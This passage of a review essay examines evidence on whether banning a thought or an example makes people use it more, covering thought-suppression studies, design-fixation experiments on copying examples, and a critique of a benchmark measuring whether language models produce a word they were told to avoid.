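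The two traditions may disagree less than they seem to. A person in a think/no-think experiment has to block a word only briefly, each time its cue appears, while a person avoiding a white bear has to keep the thought out for minutes. Think/no-think also involves many targets, which Wegner thought would weaken a monitor. Perhaps most important for bans in general, the cue on the screen ("waffle") doesn't name the forbidden word, but an instruction not to think of a white bear has to name the bear.

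Word pairs have little personal meaning, so some researchers have used thoughts and memories that people have reasons to avoid. Niczyporuk describes an experiment by Benoit and colleagues in which people suppressed thoughts of events they feared. Afterwards, they felt less anxious about those events and remembered them less well than baseline events. When Satish and colleagues had people suppress memories of their own immoral behaviour, the memories intruded less and caused less negative emotion.

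In *Improving mental health by training the suppression of unwanted thoughts*, Mamat and Anderson (2023) turned the procedure into three days of online training for 120 adults. Fears that were more intense at the outset tended to lose more vividness with training, though the correlation was weak (0.28). This tendency was the opposite of a possibility they had considered, that rebound might occur only for intense fears. There was no similar correlation for how many details people could recall.

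Three months later, the benefit was gone, and people remembered the suppressed and baseline fears equally well. This was not a delayed rebound, because people's memory for the details of the suppressed fears, and the vividness of those fears, were still far lower than earlier in the study. The baseline fears ended up at a similar level, so they may have faded with time as the others had faded earlier with suppression.

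### Traces of a suppressed image

People who report that they have kept something out of mind can be wrong. *Measuring Thought-Control Failure* (Kwok, Leys, Koenig-Robert and Pearson, 2019) looked for these hidden failures using binocular rivalry, an illusion in which a person shown a different picture in each eye sees one picture at a time instead of a blend. Having just imagined one of the pictures makes a person more likely to see that one, so the researchers could check whether trying not to imagine a picture had a similar effect.

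In five experiments with 67 people in all, suppressing a thought seemed to create traces of it that people couldn't report, but replacing it with another thought did not. This resembles the red Volkswagen result, except that here the advantage appeared while people were still trying to control the thought. People with high anxiety were worse at controlling their thoughts, and those who scored high on mindfulness were better.

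Koenig-Robert and Pearson looked for the same kind of trace in the brain in *Decoding nonconscious thought representations during successful thought suppression* (2020). People in a scanner imagined a particular fruit or vegetable, or tried not to. The researchers trained a computer program to tell from activity in visual areas which object a person was imagining, then applied it to periods when people said they had managed not to imagine the object. The program could still identify the object better than chance.

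This is good evidence that information about a suppressed image can remain in the brain while the person is unaware of it. The experiment doesn't show that suppression put the information there, because an instruction not to imagine broccoli also mentions broccoli, and no one was given a neutral mention of it for comparison. The presence of this information also doesn't mean that suppression failed in the ordinary sense, since these people said the image had not come to mind.

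The most secure finding is that people with no other task think of a target less while suppressing it than while concentrating on it. It is uncertain whether they also think of it less than people who have only heard it mentioned, because a small experiment by Slepian and colleagues suggests that they can think of it more. Ironic effects occur in the laboratory, but not reliably enough to expect one whenever people are told not to think of something. They are most likely while a person is trying to suppress a thought and is busy with another task, especially when the researcher uses an indirect measure. The evidence that the thought rebounds afterwards is thin.

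## Experiments on people told not to copy an example

Design fixation means sticking to the features of a known or shown solution when the task calls for new ones. Jansson and Smith introduced the term in 1991 for "a blind adherence to a set of ideas or concepts". *Where next for research on fixation, inspiration and creativity in design?* (Crilly and Cardoso, 2017) describes Jansson and Smith's method, which many later researchers have adopted. Student designers worked alone on a problem, and some received a picture of an existing solution. The researchers looked for features of the pictured solution in the students' designs.

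### Jansson and Smith's three problems

The problems were a bicycle rack for a car, a measuring cup for blind people and a disposable coffee cup that wouldn't spill. According to *Car-Mounted Bicycle Rack*, an entry in an online collection of design problems, the rack had to be easy to mount and easy to put a bicycle on, not damage the bike or car, and fit all makes of both. According to *Design fixation*, 导图社区's outline of the 1991 paper, the researchers counted the designs and how many of them sat on top of the car, used suction cups or had rails for the tyres. The brief named nothing to avoid, so the copying on this problem happened without a ban.

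According to the outline, the measuring cup task had 15 students in the group without an example and 16 in the group with one. Smith and colleagues also report that the example lacked an overflow device and that people who had seen it tended to leave one out too. This kind of copying would be hard to prevent with a ban, because whoever wrote the ban would first have to notice what the example lacked.

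The coffee cup problem did contain a ban. The brief in *Disposable Spill-Proof Coffee Cup*, from the same online collection, requires an inexpensive, durable cup that works with one hand and has no straw or mouthpiece. The example broke the rule against straws and mouthpieces, and people who saw it were more likely to break that rule too. If everyone worked from this brief, both groups were under the ban and differed only in whether they had seen the example, so the result shows that a ban doesn't fully cancel an example's influence. It can't show whether the ban reduced copying, had no effect or increased it, because nobody saw the example without the ban.

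Ward, Patterson and colleagues list later experiments that didn't involve cups. People invented toys, carpets, animals from other planets and names for categories, and examples influenced them even though they were told not to copy. The bans may have reduced this influence without eliminating it.

### Imaginary creatures

Two years after the design experiments, Smith and colleagues published three experiments that used tasks with no practical constraints. The experiment with imaginary creatures was the last of these. Students who saw the sample creatures had 90 seconds to study them. The researchers then took the samples away and gave everyone 20 minutes to draw. Students drew each creature from the front and the side and labelled its parts, which made legs and tails easier to identify.

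Each student's copying score was the average of three proportions: the share of their creatures with antennae, with a tail and with four legs. In the first experiment, two judges agreed closely on the creatures (a reliability of 0.90). The average score was 24% among students who saw the samples and 11% among those who didn't. In a second experiment, some students drew 23 minutes after seeing the samples, and the delay didn't significantly weaken the effect.

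The third experiment added instructions. The researchers asked one group of students for ideas "as different as possible from the examples given" and told them that "examples like those you examined restrict people's creativity". They encouraged another group to produce ideas similar to the examples, saying that these were among the best so far but that exact copies were unwelcome.

| Share of creatures with the feature | No samples | Samples only | Samples, told to be different | Samples, told to be similar |
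|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antennae | 20% | 21% | 23% | 31% |
| Tail | 16% | 34% | 53% | 62% |
| Four legs | 13% | 20% | 22% | 39% |

Tails account for nearly all of the rise from 25% to 33% in the average score of students told to be different. Taken alone, the difference in tails is borderline statistically significant. But it is the largest of three differences and nobody predicted it, so it is weak evidence of an ironic effect. The message also didn't name any features, so to obey it students had to remember samples they could no longer see and work out what the samples had in common.

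Later researchers often cite this experiment as proof that bans on copying don't work. *Thinking outside the box means thinking outside the search engine* cites it as showing that telling people not to conform to examples doesn't reduce conformity. The experiment was too small to support such a general claim. A ban that completely removed the samples' influence would have lowered the average score from 25% to 16%, and with 20 students in each group, the chance of detecting that fall was only about one in three. However, the students told not to copy scored higher on average, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 4 percentage points less copying to 20 points more, so it's unlikely that the ban completely removed the samples' influence.

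### Experiments in which a ban helped

Chrysikou and Weisberg (2003), in *The Use of Pictorial Examples in Problem Solving*, tested 89 undergraduates who were not designers on Jansson and Smith's bicycle rack and coffee cup design problems. The students worked one at a time, thinking aloud on camera, and produced as many designs as they could. One group saw no example. A second group saw an example with a description of its problematic elements. A third group saw the same example and was told not to reproduce those elements.

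The researchers scored copying in five ways. They judged how closely each design resembled the example, how many of the example's elements it reproduced, and whether it had looser similarities by analogy. They also counted the flaws the experimenter had pointed out and any others the participants had found themselves. Across these measures, students who only had the flaws described to them copied more than either of the other groups.

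This compares a ban with a mention-only control, so it is direct evidence that a ban can reduce copying. It also shows that people who are told about a flaw can still repeat it if nobody tells them to leave it out. The 2003 report concludes that the ban eliminated fixation. The fuller 2005 paper, which adds an experiment with 60 people who didn't think aloud, concludes more cautiously that such instructions can reduce it. The caution is sensible, because finding no difference between the group told not to copy and the group without an example doesn't prove that the ban removed all of the example's influence.

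In the 2005 paper, Chrysikou and Weisberg found that people copied the example even though they consulted the problem's instructions. If the coffee cup brief kept its original rule against straws, the students who copied had already been told not to use them. A second ban that referred directly to the example may have helped the others.

*The effect of explicit instructions in idea generation studies* (Vasconcelos, Neroni and Crilly, 2018) reports two other results that appear to conflict. Copying fell in an experiment by Yilmaz, Seifert and Gonzalez (2010), in *Cognitive heuristics in design*, who told students they could use the examples to understand a method but should not repeat them in their own designs. Copying persisted in an experiment by Perttula and Sipilä (2007), who asked people to use examples to awaken thoughts but not to reproduce them "as such".

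Neither result is much evidence about the effect of bans. Yilmaz and colleagues mainly wanted to teach 120 first-year students rules of thumb for generating designs, which may have given the students an alternative to copying. The words "as such" in Perttula and Sipilä's instruction can be read as allowing an altered copy.

A warning can also help without forbidding anything specific. In *Overcoming Design Fixation Through Education and Creativity Methods*, Howard, Maier and colleagues (2013) gave Jansson and Smith's problems to 12 teams of master's students. Teaching the teams about fixation reduced the number of elements they copied from the examples (p = 0.025), though the sample was small. A lesson explains the mistake more fully than the brief warning given to the students who drew creatures.

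### Uses for a car tyre

Two experiments at the University of Illinois at Chicago separated the effect of seeing examples from the effect of being told what to avoid. In each, 144 undergraduates had three minutes to list creative uses for a car tyre. Half saw five common ideas, such as making a swing or planting flowers in the tyre, which stayed on the screen throughout. Half of those students were told to avoid the five ideas, while the other half were shown them only as examples. Of the students who saw no examples, half were told to avoid ideas that many other people would think of. Copying was easy to score by checking whether a student had listed any of the five ideas.

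| Average number of the five common ideas listed | Examples in words | Examples in photographs |
|---|---|---|
| No examples (both groups) | 1.77 | 1.79 |
| Examples, no ban | 0.94 | 1.16 |
| Examples and a ban | 0.36 | 0.72 |

When the examples were in words, the ban on common ideas significantly reduced the number of them that students listed. Students who had both the examples and the ban also produced more original ideas than the other three groups combined. When the examples were photographs, the ban's effect on copying was smaller and not statistically significant. But photographs without the ban made people less original than those who saw no examples, while people who had both the photographs and the ban were about as original as those who saw no examples.

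Seeing the examples made students less likely to list them, even without a ban. The instructions had asked everybody for unusual uses, so an idea already on the screen was an obvious one to skip. A comparison with a no-mention baseline would therefore overstate the ban's effect here, because more than half of the fall from 1.77 to 0.36 came from seeing the examples.

Shin and colleagues found a similar effect for humour in 2018. People who were shown unfunny jokes and told to avoid them wrote better jokes than people who saw none. The first group had both examples and a ban, so this comparison also doesn't show whether the examples or the ban helped.

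### Five instructions about a bicycle

Vasconcelos, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *To copy or not to copy*, varied only the instruction. They asked 168 first-year engineering students at Cambridge for ways to avoid having to buy children bigger and bigger bicycles as they grow. One group of 28 was given only the problem. Five other groups of 28 also saw a sketch of a modular bicycle, with parts that people could swap to change its size. All the students had three minutes to think and ten minutes to sketch and describe their ideas.

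All students read a caption introducing the sketch as an example of how they should present their ideas. One group read only that, while the others also read an instruction about using the example's features. The strictest ban was "make sure you do not use features from this example in your own work", and a milder one was to "avoid using" such features. Of the two encouraging instructions, one was to "consider using" features from the example and the other was to make sure to use them.

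The researchers looked for five structural features of the modular bicycle: swappable parts, sockets joining the tubes, wheels with bendable spokes, an hourglass-shaped frame, and a saddle whose height couldn't be adjusted directly. They also counted how many ideas used the general principle of modularity and how many were bicycles.

Of the 303 students in the 2018 paper, 168 were already in the 2016 paper. The other 135 worked on the same problem with a sketch of a telescopic bicycle, whose tubes slid in and out. The features of this new example were extendable parts, rotating joints, wheels without spokes, an open frame and a saddle supported from one side. The researchers did not add a new group without an example, so they also scored the original no-example group's ideas for these features. For the modular bicycle, the table uses the 2016 counts, which the reanalysis changed slightly.

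| Ideas with at least one structural feature of the example | Modular bicycle | Telescopic bicycle |
|---|---|---|
| No example | 7 of 67 (10%) | 24 of 67 (36%) |
| "Make sure you do not use" | 3 of 39 (8%) | 23 of 36 (64%) |
| "Avoid using" | 6 of 35 (17%) | 15 of 39 (38%) |
| Example, no instruction | 4 of 40 (10%) | 13 of 36 (36%) |
| "Consider using" | 16 of 38 (42%) | 23 of 36 (64%) |
| "Make sure you use" | 24 of 43 (56%) | 26 of 42 (62%) |

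With both bicycles, encouragement significantly increased the use of the example's features, but the two discouraged groups, taken together, didn't differ significantly from the group given the example and no instruction or from the group that saw no example. Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that positive instructions may be more effective than negative ones.

The modular bicycle is a weak test of that conclusion. Students who saw it without an instruction used its features in 10% of their ideas, the same share as students who never saw it, so there was no measurable copying for a ban to prevent. Even if every student under a ban had obeyed it, the rate could have fallen only from 10% to zero. An encouraging instruction could have raised it by much more.

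The telescopic bicycle gives a better test because its features were more obvious solutions. They appeared in 36% of ideas even without an example, so students who obeyed the strict ban would have used them less often than that. Instead, students given the ban used them in 64% of their ideas, as often as the groups encouraged to use them. They also used the telescopic principle in 44% of their ideas, compared with 22% for students who saw the example but got no instruction.

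This looks like an ironic effect, but the evidence is weak. If all the ideas were independent, the difference between 64% and 36% would be significant (p ≈ 0.02). But some students contributed several ideas, and the number of copied features per student (1.43 against 0.84) doesn't differ significantly. The planned test combined the strict ban with the milder one, under which the rate was only 38%. With the modular bicycle, the group given the same strict wording had the lowest rate of any group. Someone who missed the words "do not" would have read the strict ban as an order to copy, but that mistake should have been just as common with the modular bicycle.

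The example's influence was more apparent in the kind of idea students had. Among students who saw no example, 60% of ideas were bicycles, and the rest included other forms of transport and policies to discourage people from buying bikes. In the groups that saw an example, between 84% and 95% of ideas were bicycles, whatever the instruction. The ban did not remove this influence, but a student could reasonably think that a ban on "features from this example" still allowed a bicycle, especially when the problem was about bicycles.

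The caption may also explain why students without an instruction copied so few features, since they may not have taken an example of how to present ideas as an example of what to propose. Or they may have chosen to avoid the example. Students who saw the telescopic bicycle produced fewer telescopic ideas than students who saw the modular one, and Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that some were deliberately avoiding whatever they had been shown. If so, the group without an instruction was already behaving somewhat as if it had been told not to copy.

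The 2016 paper also misreports the creature experiment in a way that could be mistaken for evidence of an ironic effect. It says that students told to be different used more features of the samples than students who were given the samples without any instruction, but Smith and colleagues found no significant difference between those groups. The 2018 paper describes the result correctly.

### Why the results disagree

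Much of the conflict comes from studies making different comparisons. Jansson and Smith found that people who had seen a forbidden feature used it more than people who hadn't. Chrysikou and Weisberg found that people who had seen a flawed example copied it less when they were told to avoid its flaws. A ban that reduces copying without eliminating it can produce both results. Reviews that list one result as a failure and the other as a success exaggerate the disagreement.

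Differences in the comparison groups can't fully explain the results, because the creature experiment and both bicycle studies also had groups that saw examples without any instruction. The published averages give a rough d for each experiment, where a positive value means more copying under the ban than with examples alone. It is about 0.43 for the creatures, 0.16 for the modular bicycle and 0.30 for the telescopic one, counting the strict and mild bans together. The average weighted by precision is 0.27, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.02 to 0.57. The interval just includes zero, so it doesn't quite establish an ironic effect. If the true effect was similar in all three experiments, the interval also suggests that the ban reduced copying very little, if at all.

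The wording of the bans may explain why these three experiments differ from the more successful ones. People in the creature experiment were asked for ideas unlike the samples, and the instructions in the bicycle studies ruled out "features" without specifying which. Chrysikou and Weisberg told people which elements to avoid, and the students listing uses for a tyre had five specific ideas in front of them. A person who knows exactly what is forbidden can check a design for it. Ironic process theory, however, suggests that specific bans would work less well than general ones. No experiment described here compared the two kinds of ban for the same example, and the more successful experiments also differed in other ways, such as using smaller groups or having people work alone.

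The strictness of the ban seems to matter less. The strict wording did slightly better than the mild one with the modular bicycle and worse with the telescopic one. Inattention probably doesn't explain why both wordings failed. Students could easily have skimmed a written instruction in the large lecture theatre where the bicycle studies took place, but the encouraging instructions appeared in the same place and had a clear effect.

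Scoring affects the results too. Chrysikou and Weisberg's measures included the flaws their ban covered, so a student who obeyed it was bound to score lower on at least one of them. The bicycle studies counted features that students might not have recognized as part of the example. For example, a student who draws a seat post that slides up and down may be thinking of an ordinary bicycle rather than the example design. Vasconcelos and colleagues recognize this problem and recommend that researchers report how common each feature is.

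It also matters whether researchers count features per idea or per student. Students without an example averaged 2.39 ideas each, while the groups that saw one averaged between 1.3 and 1.6. In the telescopic study, 64% of ideas under the strict ban had a feature of the example, compared with 36% of ideas from students who hadn't seen it. Per student, the figures are almost equal, at about 0.82 and 0.86 such ideas. The students without an example also described many ideas only in words, which would make their rate of using the features look too low, because a judge can't see the shape of a frame in a written description.

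Disagreement between judges probably isn't the main problem. In the telescopic study, two judges scored every idea, and their agreement, corrected for chance, ranged from 0.77 to 0.93, where 1 is perfect. The modular study had three judges who divided most of the ideas among themselves, so nobody could calculate their agreement.

Expertise doesn't explain the pattern well either. Purcell and colleagues proposed in 1993 that people fixate on an example when it overlaps with their professional knowledge, which predicts little copying by people with no design training. Chrysikou and Weisberg found that such people did copy, and that a ban reduced their copying. The students who invented creatures had no obvious expertise either, but a ban didn't reduce their copying. Smith and colleagues report that professional designers in the 1991 experiments also copied examples, but none of the experiments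 described here compares how professionals and beginners respond to the same ban.

Crilly and Cardoso point out that studies of design fixation have concentrated on generating early ideas, usually for physical products. The creature experiment gave people only 20 minutes, the bicycle studies 10 and the tyre experiments 3. A ban might work better over a longer project, in which designers can review their sketches and remove what the client ruled out.

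None of these experiments compared the same ban with and without cognitive load, so they don't test Wegner's main prediction. Chrysikou and Weisberg came closest with a pair of experiments, in which people thought aloud in one and worked silently in the other. The ban helped in both, but thinking aloud demands little compared with remembering a nine-digit number.

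## Competing explanations of why people still copy

People often keep using features they have been asked to avoid. In the creature and bicycle experiments, they used them slightly more with a ban than without one, though that difference could be chance. Ironic process theory could explain both results, but the first also has simpler explanations, none of which requires a monitor that makes forbidden ideas more accessible.

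### The example comes to mind first

Someone who has to invent a cup starts by searching memory, and a cup they saw a minute ago is likely to come to mind early. It may also block other ideas while it is in mind. Smith and colleagues favoured this explanation, partly because of experiments that Smith and Blankenship ran with a word puzzle. The solver looks for one word that goes with "apple", "house" and "family", and the answer is "tree". People who had earlier studied "apple pie", "house-warming" and "family secret" did worse than people who had studied unrelated words or none, even though nobody had banned "pie" and it was no use as an answer.

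In *The inadvertent use of prior knowledge in a generative cognitive task*, Marsh, Ward and Landau (1999) examined whether material that comes easily to mind gets into people's inventions even when they are told not to use it. In one experiment, 98 students made up names for pastas, painkillers and chemical elements. Some first studied real names, such as "spaghetti". Others studied invented names with endings that didn't suit the category, such as a pasta ending in "-ium", and the rest saw no names. The researchers told students who saw names not to copy any aspect of them. Students who saw no names used typical endings for the category in 17% of the names they made up. Studying real names raised this to 33%, and studying invented ones lowered it to 11%.

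If people copy an example only because it is easy to recall, a ban doesn't change how easily they recall it. They can still reject the example when they think of it, so they should copy less under a ban than without one, or at worst the same amount. Copying should also decrease as the example becomes harder to remember.

Marsh and colleagues found some evidence of this fading. In two other experiments, students learned nonsense words for things in six categories, such as fruits and weapons, and then invented more words under a similar ban. For some students, the words in each category followed rules about length, number of syllables and ending. The words for fruits, for instance, all had three letters and one syllable and ended in "d". Other students saw the same words shuffled among the categories, so that no rule held. Students invented words right after seeing each category in the first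 experiment, but only after seeing all six in the second.

| Average share of invented words that fit each of the category's rules | Straight after each category | After all six categories |
|---|---|---|
| Saw words that followed the rules | 37% | 21% |
| Saw the same words, shuffled | 18% | 18% |
| Saw no words | 16% | 17% |

The excess over students who saw no words fell from 21 percentage points to 4 but remained statistically significant. Time may not be the only reason, because the students had also seen words from other categories in between, which could have made them confuse the rules.

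The influence of example pictures seems to last longer than that of nonsense words. In Smith and colleagues' experiment with a 23-minute delay and no ban, students who had seen sample creatures scored 23 points above the comparison group straight away and 16 points above it after the delay. For toys, the gap was 10 points straight away and 16 after the delay. Ease of retrieval can fit the results for both pictures and nonsense words if people remember drawings longer, but neither experiment measured how long people remembered the examples.

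### People don't check where an idea came from

People may also copy an idea without checking where they got it. Psychologists call this cryptomnesia, or unconscious plagiarism, and they call the checking source monitoring. *Claiming hidden memories as one's own ideas* (2013), a review of two decades of research, treats poor source monitoring as the most plausible explanation of unconscious plagiarism. Source monitoring happens after an idea has come to mind, unlike the monitoring in Wegner's theory, where watching for an idea helps bring it to mind.

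Marsh and colleagues summarize the best-known evidence, a 1997 study by Marsh, Landau and Hicks. Students in small groups suggested ways to improve their university and to reduce traffic accidents. A week later, each student had to produce, for each topic, four ideas that nobody had offered before. About 20% of these ideas had come up in the first session. The students then identified who had thought of each idea on a list of old and new ones. On this test, the rate of plagiarism ranged from less than 1% to a few per cent.

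The students therefore hadn't entirely forgotten where the ideas came from, since they could usually tell when asked. They just didn't identify the source while they were inventing. The 20% probably also includes some coincidences, because there are only so many obvious ways to reduce traffic accidents.

When the researchers made the instruction not to repeat ideas stricter, plagiarism fell significantly but remained substantial. This fits the idea that a firm instruction makes people check more. If trying harder to avoid old ideas mainly strengthened an ironic monitor, plagiarism should have risen.

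Distraction should make source monitoring worse. *Contexts of Cryptomnesia* reports three experiments, one of which varied distraction, on what leads people to mistake other people's responses for their own. The results fitted the paper's prediction that anything that affects source monitoring also affects this mistake. Cognitive load could therefore increase copying under a ban without any ironic effect, but not above the level found without a ban.

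Being confused about who had an idea may matter less for designers than failing to check at all. In the two studies in *Unconscious Plagiarism in Recall*, people worked on improving some of the ideas from an earlier session. When they tried to recall their own ideas a week later, this work had doubled the rate at which they claimed other people's. But it had no effect on plagiarism when they tried to think of new solutions, which is closer to what a designer told not to use an example has to do.

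### People don't notice what they are repeating

A designer who has noticed the straw can leave it out, but some features of an example are harder to spot. Marsh, Bink and Hicks (1999), in *Conceptual priming in a generative problem-solving task*, showed people examples whose shared features all related to hostility. People then gave their own creations hostile features that none of the examples had. Unscrambling sentences with a mildly hostile theme had a similar effect. A ban on the examples' features wouldn't cover these new features.

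If people copy because they don't notice, they should copy less when the examples are easier to inspect. Marsh and colleagues tested this with 44 students and the nonsense words that followed rules. For about half the students, the six words stayed on the screen while they invented their own, so they could check what to avoid. The others had to rely on memory. Afterwards, students who could see the words correctly stated 53% of the rules, compared with 43% for the others. But their own words fit the rules about as often, 29% of the time compared with 28%.

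Marsh and colleagues conclude that people absorbed in inventing don't use what they know. That may be right, but the experiment is a weak test of it. Even with the words in front of them, students failed to state almost half the rules, and some of their correct answers must have been guesses. If students copied only the rules they had missed, improving their knowledge from 43% to 53% of the rules would have reduced copying only from 28% to about 23%. An experiment of this size would usually not detect a fall that small.

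A 2002 experiment by Landau and colleagues had a different result. People copied less when the researchers encouraged source monitoring, partly by changing whether the examples were physically present, according to *Exposure Effects in Design Idea Generation* (Perttula and Liikkanen, 2006). Keeping an example in sight may help only when people also have a reason to look at it.

### The copied features are common ideas

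Some apparent copying is coincidence. Extendable parts are an obvious way to adapt a bicycle to a growing child, and students who had not seen the telescopic bicycle still used its features in more than a third of their ideas. Perttula and Liikkanen add that an example of a common solution can make people look less inventive simply because it uses up an idea they would have had themselves.

In one study, half the participants saw examples at the start and the other half saw the same examples after 20 minutes. Those who saw the examples at the start came up with fewer additional kinds of solution. The other group had been able to list the obvious solutions before seeing them in the examples.

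In the 2006 paper, 16 mechanical engineering students had 20 minutes to think of automatic devices for watering house plants. Half of them saw four examples, using hanging water bags, a melting block of ice, evaporation and an electric pump. The researchers asked this group not to replicate the examples as such. They then split each idea into parts, such as where the water comes from and what moves it to the plant, and counted the different solutions for each part.

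| Average per student | Saw four examples | Saw no examples |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas | 9.4 | 8.8 |
| Kinds of solution | 12.9 | 13.0 |
| Kinds of solution not in the examples | 6.0 | 13.0 |

Students who had seen the examples did not produce any of the 14 kinds of solution in them significantly more often than students who had not. The only significant difference was in the last row, and Perttula and Liikkanen take this as evidence that the examples had used up some of the available ideas.

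However, students without examples have the same figure, 13.0, in both rows. The researchers seem to have subtracted the examples' solutions from only the other group's total, so a student who thought of a pump got credit for it only if nobody had shown them one. This is a reasonable way to measure how much each group added to what it had been given, but it doesn't show that the examples narrowed anyone's search. The two groups covered almost the same number of kinds. With eight students in each group, the study could also have missed a moderate amount of copying.

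The fact that some ideas are common can't explain copying above the no-mention baseline. Few people would think on their own to give a fruit a three-letter name ending in "d". Yet students who saw words that followed such rules gave answers that followed them more than twice as often as students who saw none.

### The instruction doesn't make clear what counts

People may be scored as breaking a ban because they understood it more narrowly than the researchers did. Marsh and colleagues told students not to copy "any aspects" of the nonsense words. The shuffled words in each category included words of one, two and three syllables, so anyone who took the instruction literally would have had to invent words of at least four. But 94% of the words these students invented had three or fewer, the same share as among students who had seen no words. They apparently didn't think the ban covered the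 number of syllables, which is understandable, since every word has some number of syllables.

A stricter ban isn't necessarily clearer. In Vasconcelos and colleagues' bicycle studies, students had to decide what a "feature" was under both the strict and the mild ban, and the strict one worked no better overall. The stricter instruction about traffic and university ideas may have worked better because a complete suggestion, such as a new speed limit, is easier to recognize than a feature of a frame.

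A better test would keep the example and the strictness of the ban the same and vary only whether the ban names the features that the judges will count. If people copy because the wording is unclear, naming the features should reduce copying, whereas ironic process theory suggests that naming them could increase copying under cognitive load.

### What would tell them apart

These explanations can all be partly true. A designer may think of the straw first because the sample had one, and draw it without checking where the idea came from. The table lists each explanation's predictions for the effect of a ban, compared with showing the example without a ban.

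| Explanation | Effect of the ban with time to think | Effect of the ban under load |
|---|---|---|
| The example comes to mind first | Less copying, or no change | A smaller reduction, or no change |
| People don't check the source | Less copying | A smaller reduction, or no change |
| People don't notice the features | No change for those features | No change for those features |
| The features are common ideas | Less copying, if people recognize them as banned | A smaller reduction, or no change |
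| The instruction is unclear | Less copying of whatever people think it covers | A smaller reduction, or no change |
| Ironic monitoring | Less copying | More copying |

Only ironic monitoring predicts that, under load, trying to avoid the example will make people copy it more than if nobody had said anything.

Even that result would need careful interpretation, because a ban on straws also mentions them in words, which the sample alone does not. The comparison group should therefore read a neutral remark, such as "The sample cup has a straw."

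No experiment described here has compared people with and without a ban on copying while also varying load, time pressure or delay in a creative task. Marsh and colleagues varied the delay but banned copying for everyone who saw examples, so they couldn't measure whether the ban's effect changed with delay. Wegner and his colleagues' experiment on sexist sentence completions comes closest. It found a reversal under time pressure but gave people no example to copy.

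A proper test would need many participants. In the invented cup example given earlier, a ban lowered the use of straws by 10 percentage points when designers had time and raised it by 10 when they were in a hurry. If the true rates matched those, researchers would need about 185 designers in each of the four groups for an 80% chance of detecting that hurry changed the ban's effect. The first bicycle experiment had 28 students in each group.

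Ironic monitoring isn't currently needed to explain why people copy examples they have been told not to use. If an example is easy to remember and people check their ideas imperfectly, we would expect it to keep some influence despite the ban. Copying would be hard to explain without ironic process theory if a large experiment found that a ban reliably increased it under mental load.

### Remedies that bear on the cause

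Copying a feature doesn't always make an idea worse. In *Constraining or Constructive?* (2019), George, Wiley and colleagues repeated the toy invention task and told people to make their toys different from the examples. People still tended to use the examples' features, but judges rated their toys as more novel than those of people who had seen no examples. Someone might borrow the ball and the electronics and still combine them in an unusual way. Removing every borrowed feature could therefore remove some good ideas too.

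Giving people several varied examples might reduce copying. If people copy because examples bring a particular pattern to mind, they should copy less when the examples share no pattern. The results for the shuffled nonsense words support this, since students who saw them wrote words that fitted a category's rules hardly more often than students who saw no words did. But variety seems to have spread the examples' influence out without removing it. In the first experiment, 47% of the words from students who saw the shuffled examples had an ending from somewhere in the whole set, compared with 35% for students who had seen none.

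Examples can also prompt ideas that are not copies. Students in Perttula and Liikkanen's study thought aloud as they worked, and in 13 cases they referred to one of the four examples just before coming up with a solution that wasn't in it. These cases made up about a quarter of the new solutions in that group.

Taking a break should help if the example becomes less accessible during it. Smith recommends returning to a problem in a new context after failing to solve it. The delay experiments offer limited support, because the influence of nonsense words faded quickly but the influence of drawings didn't fade significantly in 23 minutes. But in those experiments, the delay came before people started inventing. A designer who has already drawn three cups with straws also has their own ideas to get away from, and may need a different kind of break.

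Another remedy is to show people that they get stuck themselves. General warnings have had mixed results. In a 1942 study, Luchins told people "don't be blind", which reduced their tendency to repeat a familiar method by about 55%, but the warning in the creature experiment had no measurable benefit. Neroni and Crilly (2020), in *Enhancing creativity by demonstrating individual vulnerability to fixation*, suspected that people assume such warnings apply to others.

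The researchers recruited 168 students online and analysed results from 109. One group did Luchins's puzzle, which involves measuring out water with three jars. Five problems in a row required the same long sequence of pouring, and the next could also be solved with a much shorter one. The researchers then told these students whether they had missed the shortcut. A second group read a lecture about how repeating a method can make people miss a shorter one, and answered questions on it. A control group did arithmetic.

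Everyone then looked for the shortest path of words through grids of letters. The first six grids required a ten-letter path, but the seventh could also be solved with a six-letter one. On the seventh grid, 72% of the students who had experienced the effect still used the long path, compared with 94% of those who had only read about it and 92% of the control group. On a final grid that only the short path could solve, 33% of those who had experienced the effect succeeded, compared with 26% of those who had read about it and 18% of the control group, but these differences were not significant.

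The result suggests that making a mistake themselves helps people more than a warning does. But the students who did the jar puzzle may simply have learned that such puzzles tend to end with a shortcut. Nobody in the experiment was trying to avoid an example, so it is uncertain whether the same lesson would stop a designer from drawing a straw.

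## Tests of language models forbidden to say one word

Researchers can measure the probability that an open language model will produce a forbidden word before it writes anything, whereas psychologists have to infer how accessible the word is to a person from bell rings, reaction times or blurted answers. Two papers that measured this probability concluded that naming a word in order to ban it can make a model more likely to produce it. Neither paper's comparisons can establish that, and the data in one show that a ban usually makes the word less likely.

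### Filler text after a ban

In November 2025, Mann and colleagues released ReboundBench, a set of about 5,000 prompts. Each prompt gives a topic, bans a word and continues with 0 to 1,024 tokens of filler text. The filler is semantic (coherent text on the topic), syntactic (grammatical text with little content) or repetition (restating the surrounding text without naming the banned word). For example, a prompt about farm animals bans "sheep" and continues with semantic filler about cows and pigs. The researchers measured the probability of the banned word at the end of the prompt in nine open models, from GPT-2 Small (2019) to GPT-OSS-20B (2025).

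They treated the filler as cognitive load, but the analogy is loose. Adding filler moves the measurement further from the ban, which is more like giving someone time to forget an instruction than keeping them too busy to follow it.

The main measure compares the banned word's probability after a given amount of filler with its probability after the longest filler:

Δ(ℓ) = log₂ p(ℓ) − μ

Here ℓ is the filler's length rank, from 0 (shortest) to 1 (longest), p(ℓ) is the probability of the banned word after that much filler, and μ is the average of log₂ p over the longest 5% of fillers. The result is in bits, and each extra bit means the word is twice as likely. Mann and colleagues call any positive value rebound. They assume that the ban has mostly worn off after the longest filler, so the word is back at its natural probability.

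But the effect of a recent mention of the word also fades. Writers tend to repeat words they have recently used, and language models learn this pattern from their training text. A model is therefore likely to give "sheep" a higher probability soon after the word appears than 1,000 tokens later, with or without a ban. The invented figures below show how this could produce a high score.

| Filler | Probability of "sheep" after a neutral mention (invented) | Probability of "sheep" after a ban (invented) |
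|---|---|---|
| None | 1.6% | 0.8% |
| Longest | 0.1% | 0.1% |

In this example, the ban halves the word's probability when there is no filler. The measure leaves out the middle column and compares 0.8% with 0.1%, which gives a rebound of 3 bits.

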